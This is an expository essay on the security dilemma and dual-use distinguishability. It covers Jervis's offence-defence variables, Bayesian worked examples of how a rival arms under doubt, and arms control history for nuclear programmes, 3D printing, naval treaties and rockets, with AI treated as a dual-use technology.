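# Telling Civilian from Military AI: Dual-Use Distinguishability and the Security Dilemma

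## What a security dilemma is, and what makes a technology dual-use

Many technologies, including drones, rockets, nuclear reactors and artificial intelligence (AI), have both civilian and military uses. A state that watches a rival develop such a technology often cannot tell which use the rival intends, and it may arm in case the use is military. Scholars of international relations treat this as a branch of an older problem, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. *Fear Factor*, a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, credits John Herz with coining the term in 1950. Most of the theory that scholars now use or dispute comes from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

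### Anarchy and the spiral

No authority above states can protect them from one another or make them keep their promises, a condition scholars call anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. Inside a country, people can usually make themselves safer without frightening others. Jervis gives the example of a householder whose barred windows alarm only burglars. States have few precautions that harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that size could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the Germans knew that Britain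 could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Leaders also cannot see each other's intentions. Even a government that knows its neighbour is peaceful today cannot be sure the neighbour's next government will be, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

Anarchy and uncertainty can lead two peaceful states to arm against each other. For example, states A and B both want only to be left alone, but A's leaders cannot be sure of B, so they buy tanks as a precaution. B's leaders see tanks that could cross the border, and they buy tanks too. A's leaders assume B knows that their purchase was a precaution, so they can explain B's tanks only as hostility, and they buy more. Both states have now spent a lot of money, neither is safer than before, and each thinks worse of the other. Jervis calls this the spiral model. He illustrates the thinking that feeds it with the US Senate's 1949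 hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of Soviet guilt.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) identifies a gap in this story. If a frightened state and an aggressive state would both have bought those tanks, the purchase is no evidence of which kind A is, and B should not change its opinion of A. B has reason to think worse of A only if it suspects that A was already safe enough without them. B's leaders may still misread the purchase, and often do. The American "pivot" to Asia under President Obama fits this refinement well. According to Glaser's *Foreign Affairs* article, China believed that the United States already had enough forces in the region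 for their stated purpose, so it took the additional ones as a sign of hostility.

### The choice as a stag hunt

Game theory makes the trust problem exact. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if every one of them stays at his post, and then they all eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. For states, staying at the post means restraint and chasing the rabbit means arming. Give each outcome a number, with higher numbers better for the state whose choice it is:

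| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 1 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome for both sides, so neither has any wish to cheat. The trouble lies in the 1, the payoff for holding back alone. Let *p* be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the rival will hold back. Then:

- holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average;
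- arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average.

Holding back is the better choice when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2. A state that thinks its rival will more likely than not arm will therefore arm itself, although it would prefer that neither did. The rival makes the same calculation, so it has to consider what the first state expects it to do. Doubt on either side can be enough to produce the outcome both wanted to avoid.

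The figure of one half depends on the payoffs, and Jervis gives only a ranking of the outcomes. If a state that holds back alone risks destruction, its payoff might be −5 instead of 1. Holding back is then worth 9*p* − 5, and it beats arming only when *p* > 7/8. Jervis argues that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and that large or well-protected states can wait and see. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was about how bad it would be to hold back alone. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain". The two camps could have disagreed about the bomb even if they had the same view of what Moscow was likely to do.

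Jervis also found an official who reasoned this way. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. Nicholson favoured building. He never listed the case in which neither side built a railway, the top left cell of the table.

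The stag hunt covers only part of the problem. Jervis lists the security dilemma as something international politics adds to the game. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit lets the others down, but he gains nothing he could use to attack them.

### Jervis's two variables

The security dilemma is worse in some situations than in others, which anarchy alone can't explain because it is always present. Jervis explains the variation with two variables that determine when making one state safer makes another less safe.

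The severity of a security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If fifty cents' worth of fortification offsets a dollar's worth of attacking force, a state can answer a hundred dollars of new tanks with fifty dollars of fortification. Its rival needs to spend still less in response, and the reactions die away. If defence costs more than attack, each reaction is bigger than the last. When striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful government will feel pressure to do so in a crisis. European leaders in 1914 believed that the advantage lay with attacking, and with attacking first, but the war showed, with enormous loss of life, that trenches and machine guns favoured the defence.

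The other variable is offence-defence distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell weapons and postures that only protect from those that can attack. (Jervis calls this "differentiation".) A fort cannot advance into a neighbour's territory. Russia gave its railways a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which hampered the supply of any army crossing the border in either direction. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify. They have to wait for the enemy to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Jervis grants that no clean definition exists and that in many cases nobody can make the judgement. Still, most delegations at the interwar disarmament conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack.

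Crossing the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars | A security dilemma, but a milder one; peaceful states may find ways to be safe together |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

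Jervis thinks that most of history comes closest to the top right cell, since attacking is usually harder than defending but armies and mobile guns can do both. Europe before 1914 resembles the top left. Oddly, he also says the doubly stable world would have existed in that same decade if decision-makers had understood their weapons. A period's place in the table therefore depends as much on what people believed about the technology as on the technology itself.

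Of the two variables, the difference between offensive and defensive postures matters more. Jervis writes that a clear difference "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma, while a defensive advantage can only soften it. In the stag hunt, the state that held back got the worst payoff because restraint left it unprotected. When forts are visibly different from invasion forces, a state can protect itself by building forts without threatening anyone. Its neighbours can see that it has chosen not to build an invasion force, so peaceful states can recognise one another. A state that plans to attack has to acquire the equipment first, usually in plain view, so its neighbours can keep their forces small until they see that happening. Governments that want an arms control treaty can also easily identify which weapons to ban.

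This escape can fail if offence is cheap enough, because a peaceful state may then buy offensive weapons when it cannot afford to protect itself by other means. It can also fail when a state has promised to defend a distant ally and so needs forces that can advance, as France did when it guaranteed the countries of Eastern Europe after the First World War. Even a reassuring posture is evidence only about the present government. Jervis admits that treaties banning offensive weapons have been rare, but he leaves open whether this is because states do not want to guarantee each other's safety or because offensive and defensive weapons are too hard to tell apart.

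Rosato (2026) rejects more of the scheme, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete, whatever the state of military technology. If that is right, the bottom row of the table offers great powers little comfort, and clearer signs of peaceful use would do little to calm a rivalry between them. The offence-defence balance also has critics. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small, cheap force is then enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so they do worst somewhere in the middle of the range. This result comes from one model and does not challenge Jervis's second variable, which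 matters most for dual-use technology.

### Security seekers and greedy states

The discussion so far has assumed that both states are peaceful, but real rivals may not be. Glaser separates security seekers, which want only to be safe, from greedy states, which would expand even if they were safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he explains that he avoids the more common words "aggressive" and "expansionist" because they blur these two motives. A security seeker can also expand. Jervis gives the example of the French government in 1799, which wanted no new conquests but went on the offensive because it saw no other way to break up the coalition against it.

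Greedy states and security seekers call for opposite policies. Glaser describes the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state as deterrence, which means strengthening one's forces and showing resolve. The same policy toward a security seeker worsens the spiral. Mistaking a greedy state for a security seeker does at least as much harm. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to look for fear behind a state's threatening behavior, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

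A greedy rival also changes the payoffs. Its best outcome is to arm while the other side holds back, so the 4 and the 3 in the payoff table trade places. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2*p* and arming is worth 2 + 2*p*, so arming is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no amount of trust helps. Glaser adds that a security seeker facing a greedy state may develop these preferences too, since expansion could now make it safer. Some of his game theorist colleagues object that a player's payoffs should not vary with the opponent.

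Many states are probably both greedy and insecure. Glaser's article offers Russia as a likely example, since it attacked Ukraine both because it believes Ukraine should be part of Russia and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion. Other states can't show restraint toward such a state without tempting it to expand, or be firm without making it feel more threatened. Glaser does not claim to have a good policy for this case, and nobody else seems to have one.

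### Arms races and technologies with more than one use

In an arms race, two or more states build up their military capabilities in response to one another, as Britain and Germany did with their fleets before 1914. Arms races are not always a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser judges a buildup by whether it is the best way for a state to be secure in the circumstances it faces. If so, the state should arm, even at some risk of war; otherwise, arming makes it less safe. People also use "race" more loosely, for companies or countries competing to be first with a technology, and scholars disagree about which sense fits the rivalry over AI.

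A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A small drone, for example, can film a wedding or scout a trench. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), think that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone does not separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. Technologies differ in their dual-use distinguishability, which is how easily an outside state can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, and a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

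Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time and leads to inventions that depend on it. The usual example is electricity, which first lit houses and later ran factory motors, refrigerators and telephones. A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. Long-range rockets, for example, launch satellites and deliver warheads but have few other uses. AI is both. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) describes it as an enabling technology, which engineers build into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems rather than deploy as a weapon in its own right. He adds that commercial demand drives AI's development, whereas armed forces developed most of the major military technologies of the past.

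Jervis's theory has little to offer on dual-use technology. It covers how states judge whether each other's weapons are for attack or defence, and it was, in Vaynman and Volpe's word, "agnostic" about the line between military and civilian. Jervis came close to the subject once, when he observed that states take more alarm at a rival's new railway if the line has no commercial value, because then the rival can only want it for military reasons. That observation does not settle what neighbours should conclude about a railway that would pay for itself in freight and could also carry an army.

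## How doubt about a technology's use leads a rival to arm

A railway that makes money from freight can also carry troops, so a neighbouring state can't be sure why it was built. Suppose one state builds such a line up to its border. The neighbour can see the track, but it has to look for signs of the line's purpose. Platforms long enough for troop trains at a village station would suggest a military use, and grain silos a commercial one. The neighbour starts with a belief based partly on how closely the builder's firms work with its army, and each sign shifts that belief. It then compares the cost of arming with what it would lose if soldiers came down the line and found it unprepared, weighted by how likely that is. If the expected loss is larger, the neighbour arms. The builder then sees new forces across the border and has to work out what they are for.

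Dual-use distinguishability affects how much a neighbouring state can learn from signs of whether a technology is for civilian or military use. How the state responds depends on how much it learns, how suspicious it already was, and how much it stands to lose.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and describe no real pair of states. The neighbour starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the builder's aims are military, and then looks for a military-looking sign. If distinguishability is high, the sign might appear 90% of the time when the aims are military and 10% of the time when they are civilian. Out of 100 such builders, 20 have military aims and 18 of those show the sign. Another 80 have civilian aims, and 8 of those show it too. So 26 builders show the sign and 18 of them are military, which is 69%. Of the 74 that don't show it, only 2 are military, or 3%.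 This is Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence:

P(military | sign) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

If distinguishability is low, the sign might appear 55% of the time when the aims are military and 45% when they are civilian. Even after looking carefully, a neighbour that began with a 20% estimate of military aims would raise it only to 23% if it saw the sign and lower it only to 17% if it didn't.

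In this example, the neighbour loses 10 units if it arms and 100 if it is unprepared for a military programme. Arming prevents the whole of the 100-unit loss. If the neighbour believes with probability *q* that the builder's aims are military, it loses 100*q* on average by staying unarmed, so it arms when *q* is above 10%. With blurred signs, its belief is either 23% or 17%, depending on which sign it sees. Both are above 10%, so it always arms, even when the builder is peaceful. With clear signs, it arms only after seeing the military-looking sign, so a peaceful builder avoids facing an armed neighbour 90% of the time.

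If the cost of arming rises to 30, the threshold rises to 30%. With blurred signs the neighbour never arms, because 23% and 17% are both below the threshold. With clear signs it still arms at 69%, and it does so against one in ten peaceful builders. Clearer signs therefore lead to more arming in this case. The neighbour still benefits from them, since its average cost falls from 20 to just under 10, but the peaceful builder would have been better off with blurred signs.

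Signs of middling quality can be worse for a peaceful builder than either extreme. The table adds a third case, in which the military-looking sign appears 65% of the time for military aims and 35% for civilian ones:

| Quality of the signs | Belief after a military-looking sign | Belief without one | Chance of arming against a peaceful builder, if arming costs 10 | The same, if arming costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
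| Clear (90% and 10%) | 69% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Middling (65% and 35%) | 32% | 12% | 100% | 35% |
| Blurred (55% and 45%) | 23% | 17% | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, the middling sign is just reliable enough for the neighbour to act on, but peaceful builders still often trigger it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find the same pattern in a model where one state moves first and the other observes that move imperfectly. For some parameter values, hostile responses are most frequent when the rate of misperception is intermediate. They call this the "so-so signals are worst" effect.

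The neighbour's starting suspicion, previously set at 20%, matters as much as the cost of arming. With that cost back at 10, a blurred sign never leads the neighbour to arm if its suspicion starts below about 8%. If its suspicion starts above 50%, it arms even when clear signs point to a civilian purpose, so better signs would not help the builder. Blur makes a peaceful builder worse off only between those figures. Low distinguishability therefore aggravates a security dilemma only where distrust and the stakes are high enough for the neighbour to act on a doubt, and it makes little difference where distrust is extreme.

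The stakes vary a good deal between countries. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor made its intentions plain and still stop it. Austria had strong powers on several sides and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed itself. In the terms of the example, being unprepared was far more dangerous for Austria, so its threshold for acting was lower and a doubtful sign was less useful to it. Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, a right that Britain rejected.

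The example also treats the builder's purpose as settled, whereas a peaceful builder may itself arm out of fear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add to the stag hunt a chance that the rival will be aggressive whatever happens. Score mutual peace as 1 and mutual conflict as 0. Let *l* be the loss to a state that holds back while the other strikes, and *g*, which is less than 1, the payoff for striking a state that holds back. Write *m* for each side's estimate of the chance that the other is of this kind. Peace is possible only if

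*m* ≤ 1 / (1 + *l* / (1 − *g*))

If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 4.5, the limit is 10%. Above that limit, both sides choose conflict even if both are peaceful. Peace is possible below it but not guaranteed, because each side may still expect the other to arm.

### Hiding a military aim and proving a peaceful one

When military and civilian programmes produce nearly the same evidence, a state with military aims can build in the open and call the work commercial. This makes it hard for a state with peaceful aims to reassure a suspicious rival, because it could show the same evidence if it were lying. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said the same if it had wanted the bomb.

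Doubt can also lead to preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), peace prevails if everyone can see a rival's military investments, because the threat of preventive war deters the rival from trying a sudden build-up. If investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its adversaries know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. The paper's main case is the Iraq War of 2003. Debs and Monteiro are concerned with investments that outsiders may fail to see, but a dual-use programme can create much the same uncertainty even when outsiders can see it, because they can't see its purpose.

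A peaceful state could try to reassure its rival by giving something up. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) works out when this can succeed. A concession with no military value would not reassure the rival, because an aggressive state would make it too. A very large one might leave a peaceful state exposed. A persuasive concession falls between the two and is risky enough that an aggressive state would refuse it. In Kydd's model, weak states and states that would lose a lot from arms racing and war are especially likely to show this kind of restraint. Giving up a dual-use technology also means giving up its civilian benefits. A state that tore up its railway would remove the threat to its neighbour, but it would also lose the freight. A peaceful state may value the freight more than an aggressive one does, so it could find the concession harder to make.

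### How the builder reads the response

When civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart and a state arms once its suspicion passes 10%, a frightened neighbour would arm whatever it saw, and a greedy one would arm too. By the logic of Glaser's correction to the spiral model, a peaceful builder that sees its neighbour arm therefore learns nothing about the neighbour's motives and should not think worse of it. The builder may still arm. If it began with a 20% suspicion and faces the same trade-offs, it was over the threshold before the neighbour did anything. Two peaceful states can thus end up armed against each other without either having become more hostile.

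Governments often become more hostile. Jervis observes that states underestimate how much they menace others, and a government that knows its railway is for grain will find it hard to believe that anyone thought otherwise. In earlier work, he also held that states tend to assume the worst when they can't infer a rival's motives from its forces. Glaser objects in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that assuming the worst is a mistake in reasoning and can support needlessly provocative policies. His objection is about how governments ought to reason, and they may still assume the worst in practice.

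Clear signs create a different danger. In the example, a frightened neighbour with clear signs arms against a peaceful builder only 10% of the time. If a greedy neighbour always arms, and the builder started at 20%, the sight of new forces across the border should raise its suspicion to 71%:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

The builder's conclusion is sensible but wrong, because the builder doesn't know that its neighbour happened to see a misleading sign. This mistake doesn't require any psychological bias. Kydd reaches a similar result in his model of an arms race, where a security seeker that trusts its rival can refrain from building. So when a state does build, its rival has good reason to conclude that the state is either greedy or afraid.

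Acemoglu and Wolitzky model such mistakes in a repeated game in which the two states take turns to move first and one occasionally misreads a peaceful move as hostile. If both know what each has perceived, two peaceful states eventually recognise each other as peaceful and stay at peace. If each knows only its own perceptions, a single misreading at the start can trap them in conflict for good, even when misreadings are very rare. A state that sees a hostile move in the second round cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive or is peaceful but misread the state's own first move.

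The trap depends on strong assumptions, including that states look no further ahead than the current round and that nobody ever mistakes a hostile move for a peaceful one. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the players a very short memory, the conflict ends from time to time, because a state that can't remember how it began eventually decides that it probably began by accident. Still, the comparison between known and private perceptions suggests that it helps for a neighbour to explain which platform alarmed it. If the builder believes the explanation, it may discount the neighbour's tanks as a sign of hostility.

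### How this doubt relates to offence and defence

Doubt about whether a technology's use is civilian or military is part of the older doubt about whether arms are for attack or defence. A neighbour cares whether a programme is military because a military programme might threaten it. If the technology's only military use were to defend home territory, few neighbours would care whether its purpose was civilian. Suppose that half of all military programmes are useful for attack and that the neighbour cannot tell which half. In the blurred case, its estimate of the danger then falls from 23% to about 12% after a military-looking sign, and from 17% to about 8% after a civilian-looking one. With a threshold of 10%, it now arms only after the military-looking sign, whereas before it armed after either.

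The two kinds of distinguishability, military from civilian and offensive from defensive, can fail separately. A neighbour may know for certain that a programme is military but have no idea whether it is for attack, in which case clear signs of military use only confirm its fears. The builder has the same problem with the neighbour's tanks, which are plainly military but could be for attack or defence. Conversely, a state may have visibly defensive forces and also a large civilian industry that could quickly equip an invasion. If an attacker can build up most of what it needs as civilian equipment, its neighbours lose much of the warning that distinguishable postures give them in Jervis's scheme.

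Even if states knew exactly which programmes were military, they would still find it hard to reassure each other. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, every kind of state adopts defensive forces, so having them proves little, and a state must make large concessions to show benign motives. Jervis's examples include forts that could serve an aggressor. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German Foreign Minister looked forward to fortifications in the west that would keep France out of Germany and make the countries of Central Europe reconsider their foreign policies.

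Even without any doubt about civilian use, a small doubt about whether attack or defence has the advantage can lead states to arm. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that each get a slightly inaccurate reading of the balance between attack and defence. A state whose reading favours attack will arm. A state whose reading slightly favours defence would rather not arm, but it knows that its rival may have received a reading more favourable to attack and be about to arm, so it arms too. A state whose reading favours defence a little more can foresee this and also arms, and the same reasoning applies however strongly a reading favours defence. Cooperation therefore fails even when both states are certain that defence has the advantage and each is certain that the other knows it.

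The proof assumes that arming is a fairly safe choice for a state that is unsure of its rival, and few cabinets reason through as many layers of belief as it requires. Acharya and Ramsay treat these layers as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them. They also let the two states talk before choosing, and in many versions of the model this does not change the outcome. Their model does not include doubt about whether a programme is military at all, but adding it is unlikely to make arming easier to avoid.

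### Nuclear programmes and 3D printing

Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, set out the concept of dual-use distinguishability in a 2019 article of that name about nuclear programmes. A country that enriches uranium for power stations gains much of what it needs to make a bomb, a capacity known as nuclear latency. Yet some countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without provoking a crisis, while others with similar equipment have faced threats of attack. Volpe attributes the difference partly to what other states could tell about each programme's purpose. A new technology affects the security dilemma only if it makes weapons easier to produce. How severe the dilemma is then depends on whether the technology also makes military and civilian aims harder to tell apart.

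He describes the first years of the atomic age as the extreme case of indistinguishability, because nuclear technology then had no civilian uses and any investment in it frightened other states. Those years seem a better example of distinguishability. Without civilian uses, any nuclear programme was plainly military, and knowing that reassured nobody. Distinguishability helps peaceful states only when the technology has a peaceful use that others can see them choose.

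A country suspected of building a bomb is in danger, since rivals may start programmes of their own or attack before its first weapon is ready. Volpe lists several ways for a country with civilian aims to avoid this danger. It can limit its capacity to produce weapons material and accept intrusive inspections. It can also rely on foreign suppliers, who could cut it off if it turned to weapons, or ask outside powers to guarantee its promises. These measures are credible for the reason Kydd gives: a government intent on a bomb would find them hard to accept.

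Volpe's article examines an emerging technology, additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in which a machine builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. It could make it harder to tell whether a nuclear programme is civilian or military. Visitors to a conventional factory can get some idea of what it makes from its moulds and special tools. A printer can switch from one part to another without new tooling, and its owner can email a design abroad without it passing through customs. A weapons programme could even produce parts openly at a civilian plant.

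Volpe borrows a scenario from earlier work with Wyatt Hoffman. A company prints fuel for reactors, and on a routine visit an inspector finds a file for printing a sphere of plutonium. The company says the file belongs to an experiment and has nothing to do with weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans countries without nuclear weapons from making them but does not list the activities that count as making them, so it is unclear whether the file breaks any rule.

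The same machines could also make a nuclear programme's purpose clearer. Suppliers already fit industrial printers with sensors that send back data for commercial reasons. If they shared this data across the nuclear supply chain, they could track sensitive designs, machines and materials continuously, whereas inspectors see a plant only on the day they visit. Ordinary energy programmes would leave a recognisable pattern that a weapons programme would find hard to imitate. Those running them would also have commercial and security reasons to join the system, so a country that stayed out would draw attention. Whether 3D printing moves the signs toward 55 and 45 or toward 90 and 10 depends more on who can see the printer's records and whether the owner can falsify them than on the printer itself.

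Volpe offered this theory to guide research and did not test it. When he wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had used 3D printing to make nuclear weapons. He also took seriously the possibility that 3D printing would change nothing. Scott Kemp had argued that countries had long been able to make the parts for simple gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in basic machine shops. Automated precision machine tools, an earlier advance of the same kind, had little visible effect on relations between states.

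The theory is least settled about technologies that only partly blur the line between civilian and military use. Volpe puts most of the dual-use equipment in nuclear programmes in this group. In one place he expects added blur to cause an intense security dilemma for such programmes, but in another he predicts a mild one, in which a country seeking the bomb can use the ambiguity to delay a confrontation. The worked example allows for both. At a starting suspicion of 20%, the middling signs led the neighbour to arm every time when arming was cheap, and in about two out of five cases when it was expensive.

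## What makes uses hard to tell apart, and what arms control history shows

Four years after Volpe's article on nuclear programmes, he and Jane Vaynman, a political scientist then at Temple University, compared a version of the article's theory with the record of arms control. States have limited many weapons that have civilian counterparts, including battleships, combat aircraft and long-range missiles, but have failed to limit others, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe asked how much of this difference comes from the technology itself. They did not study whether doubt about a rival's purposes makes states arm in the first place, but the two questions are closely related, because states that arm out of suspicion could stop if they found limits that each trusted the other to keep.

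### Four attributes of distinguishability and two of integration

Vaynman and Volpe judge dual-use distinguishability by four attributes:

| Attribute | Uses are easy to tell apart when | Uses are hard to tell apart when |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | The military version is large or looks different | The two versions are tiny or identical |
| Development pathways | Each version needs its own equipment and methods | The same equipment and methods produce both |
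| Deployment patterns | Armed forces and civilians operate the technology in different places and ways | They operate it in much the same way |
| Conversion speed | Turning a civilian capability to military use takes a long time | It takes little time |

The first three affect what an observer can learn by looking. A warship has heavy armour and large guns. A navy could once disguise one as a merchant ship, but the changes made it a worse warship. Conversion speed affects how long the observer's conclusion stays true. A neighbour might correctly decide that a factory is making delivery trucks, but that offers little reassurance if the factory could switch to armoured cars in a week.

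When the attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe decide which matter most for the technology, then give it a single score of high or low.

Vaynman and Volpe pair distinguishability with integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Integration has two attributes, the range of uses and the marginal cost, or what it costs to produce and field one more unit. Cheap technologies with many uses spread widely. They score the military and civilian sides separately because the two can differ a great deal. Armies use artillery in most of what they do, for example, but its main civilian use is avalanche control.

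### Detection and disclosure

Integration matters because of inspections. States that agree to limit a technology need a way to catch cheating (the detection problem). But inspectors who get close enough to catch it will also see other things that the inspected state may not want a rival to know (the disclosure problem).

The idea comes from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They try to explain why two states both arm when they could often reach the same political settlement without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, so they look for why a state would keep inspectors out.

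In their model, one state may arm and the other watches. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the value that an agreement saves by sparing both states the cost of arming and conflict, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let *G* be what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with what it would get if caught. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, an agreement deters cheating when

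[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the new weapon becomes known or because monitors catch the attempt first. The right side is the expected gain from trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *λ* is 0.1 and *k* is 1. Monitors then have to catch at least 44% of attempts if success is worth 60, and at least 89% if it is worth 100.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because as it becomes more intrusive, the watching state learns more about the other's weaknesses. At some point, the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If that point comes at 70%, the states can reach an agreement when success is worth 60 but not when it is worth 100. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and in this model the two sides would always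 reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

Low distinguishability means inspectors need to see more to reach a given rate of detection, and high integration means that what they see reveals more sensitive information. If a technology has both problems, there may be no level of monitoring that is thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

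In the model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Omitting false alarms is a serious flaw for dual-use technology, because when a state builds it for peaceful purposes, much of its neighbours' fear comes from misleading signs.

The limit on how much inspection states will accept can change. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on intermediate-range missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because it would let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their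 generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

### Four zones and 29 episodes

Vaynman and Volpe combine the two scores into four zones. They call the worst one the dead zone.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | What they expect | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Few obstacles | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Agreements with no inspections or restricted ones | 16 | 16 |
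| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Narrow agreements with intrusive inspections | 6 | 3 |
| Dead zone | Low | High | Almost no workable agreements | 5 | 1 |

The episodes come from 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space systems) changed enough that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two periods, which makes 29 episodes. To avoid missing any successes, they checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. For each episode they scored the technology, described what happened when states tried to limit it, and rated how well the outcome fitted their theory. They rate the support as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five, and they find no evidence against the theory in any episode.

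The last column of the table counts the listed outcomes, including three agreements that victors imposed on defeated countries. States reached some kind of agreement much more often when distinguishability was high (all 18 episodes) than when it was low (four of 11). Among those 11 episodes, they reached agreement in three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration. Integration may matter too, but 11 episodes are too few to tell.

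Most of the episodes fall in the disclosure zone, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are typical. The treaties limited battleships and other warships without inspections. Navies would not have welcomed foreign inspectors in their dockyards, but none were needed because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty thought inspection plainly unnecessary for counting a rival's ships.

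### How rockets became easier to tell apart

In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. At the time, both countries often used the same rockets to launch satellites and to carry warheads. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 missile, and the United States had used modified Atlas missiles to launch its Mercury capsules.

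American intelligence knew where the main Soviet launch sites were but could not tell the space programme from the missile programme, because they shared boosters and launch pads. The American proposal therefore required each side to declare its factories for missiles and space boosters, announce every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. Each side would also have to explain what every booster was for, so that neither could stockpile them for use as missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

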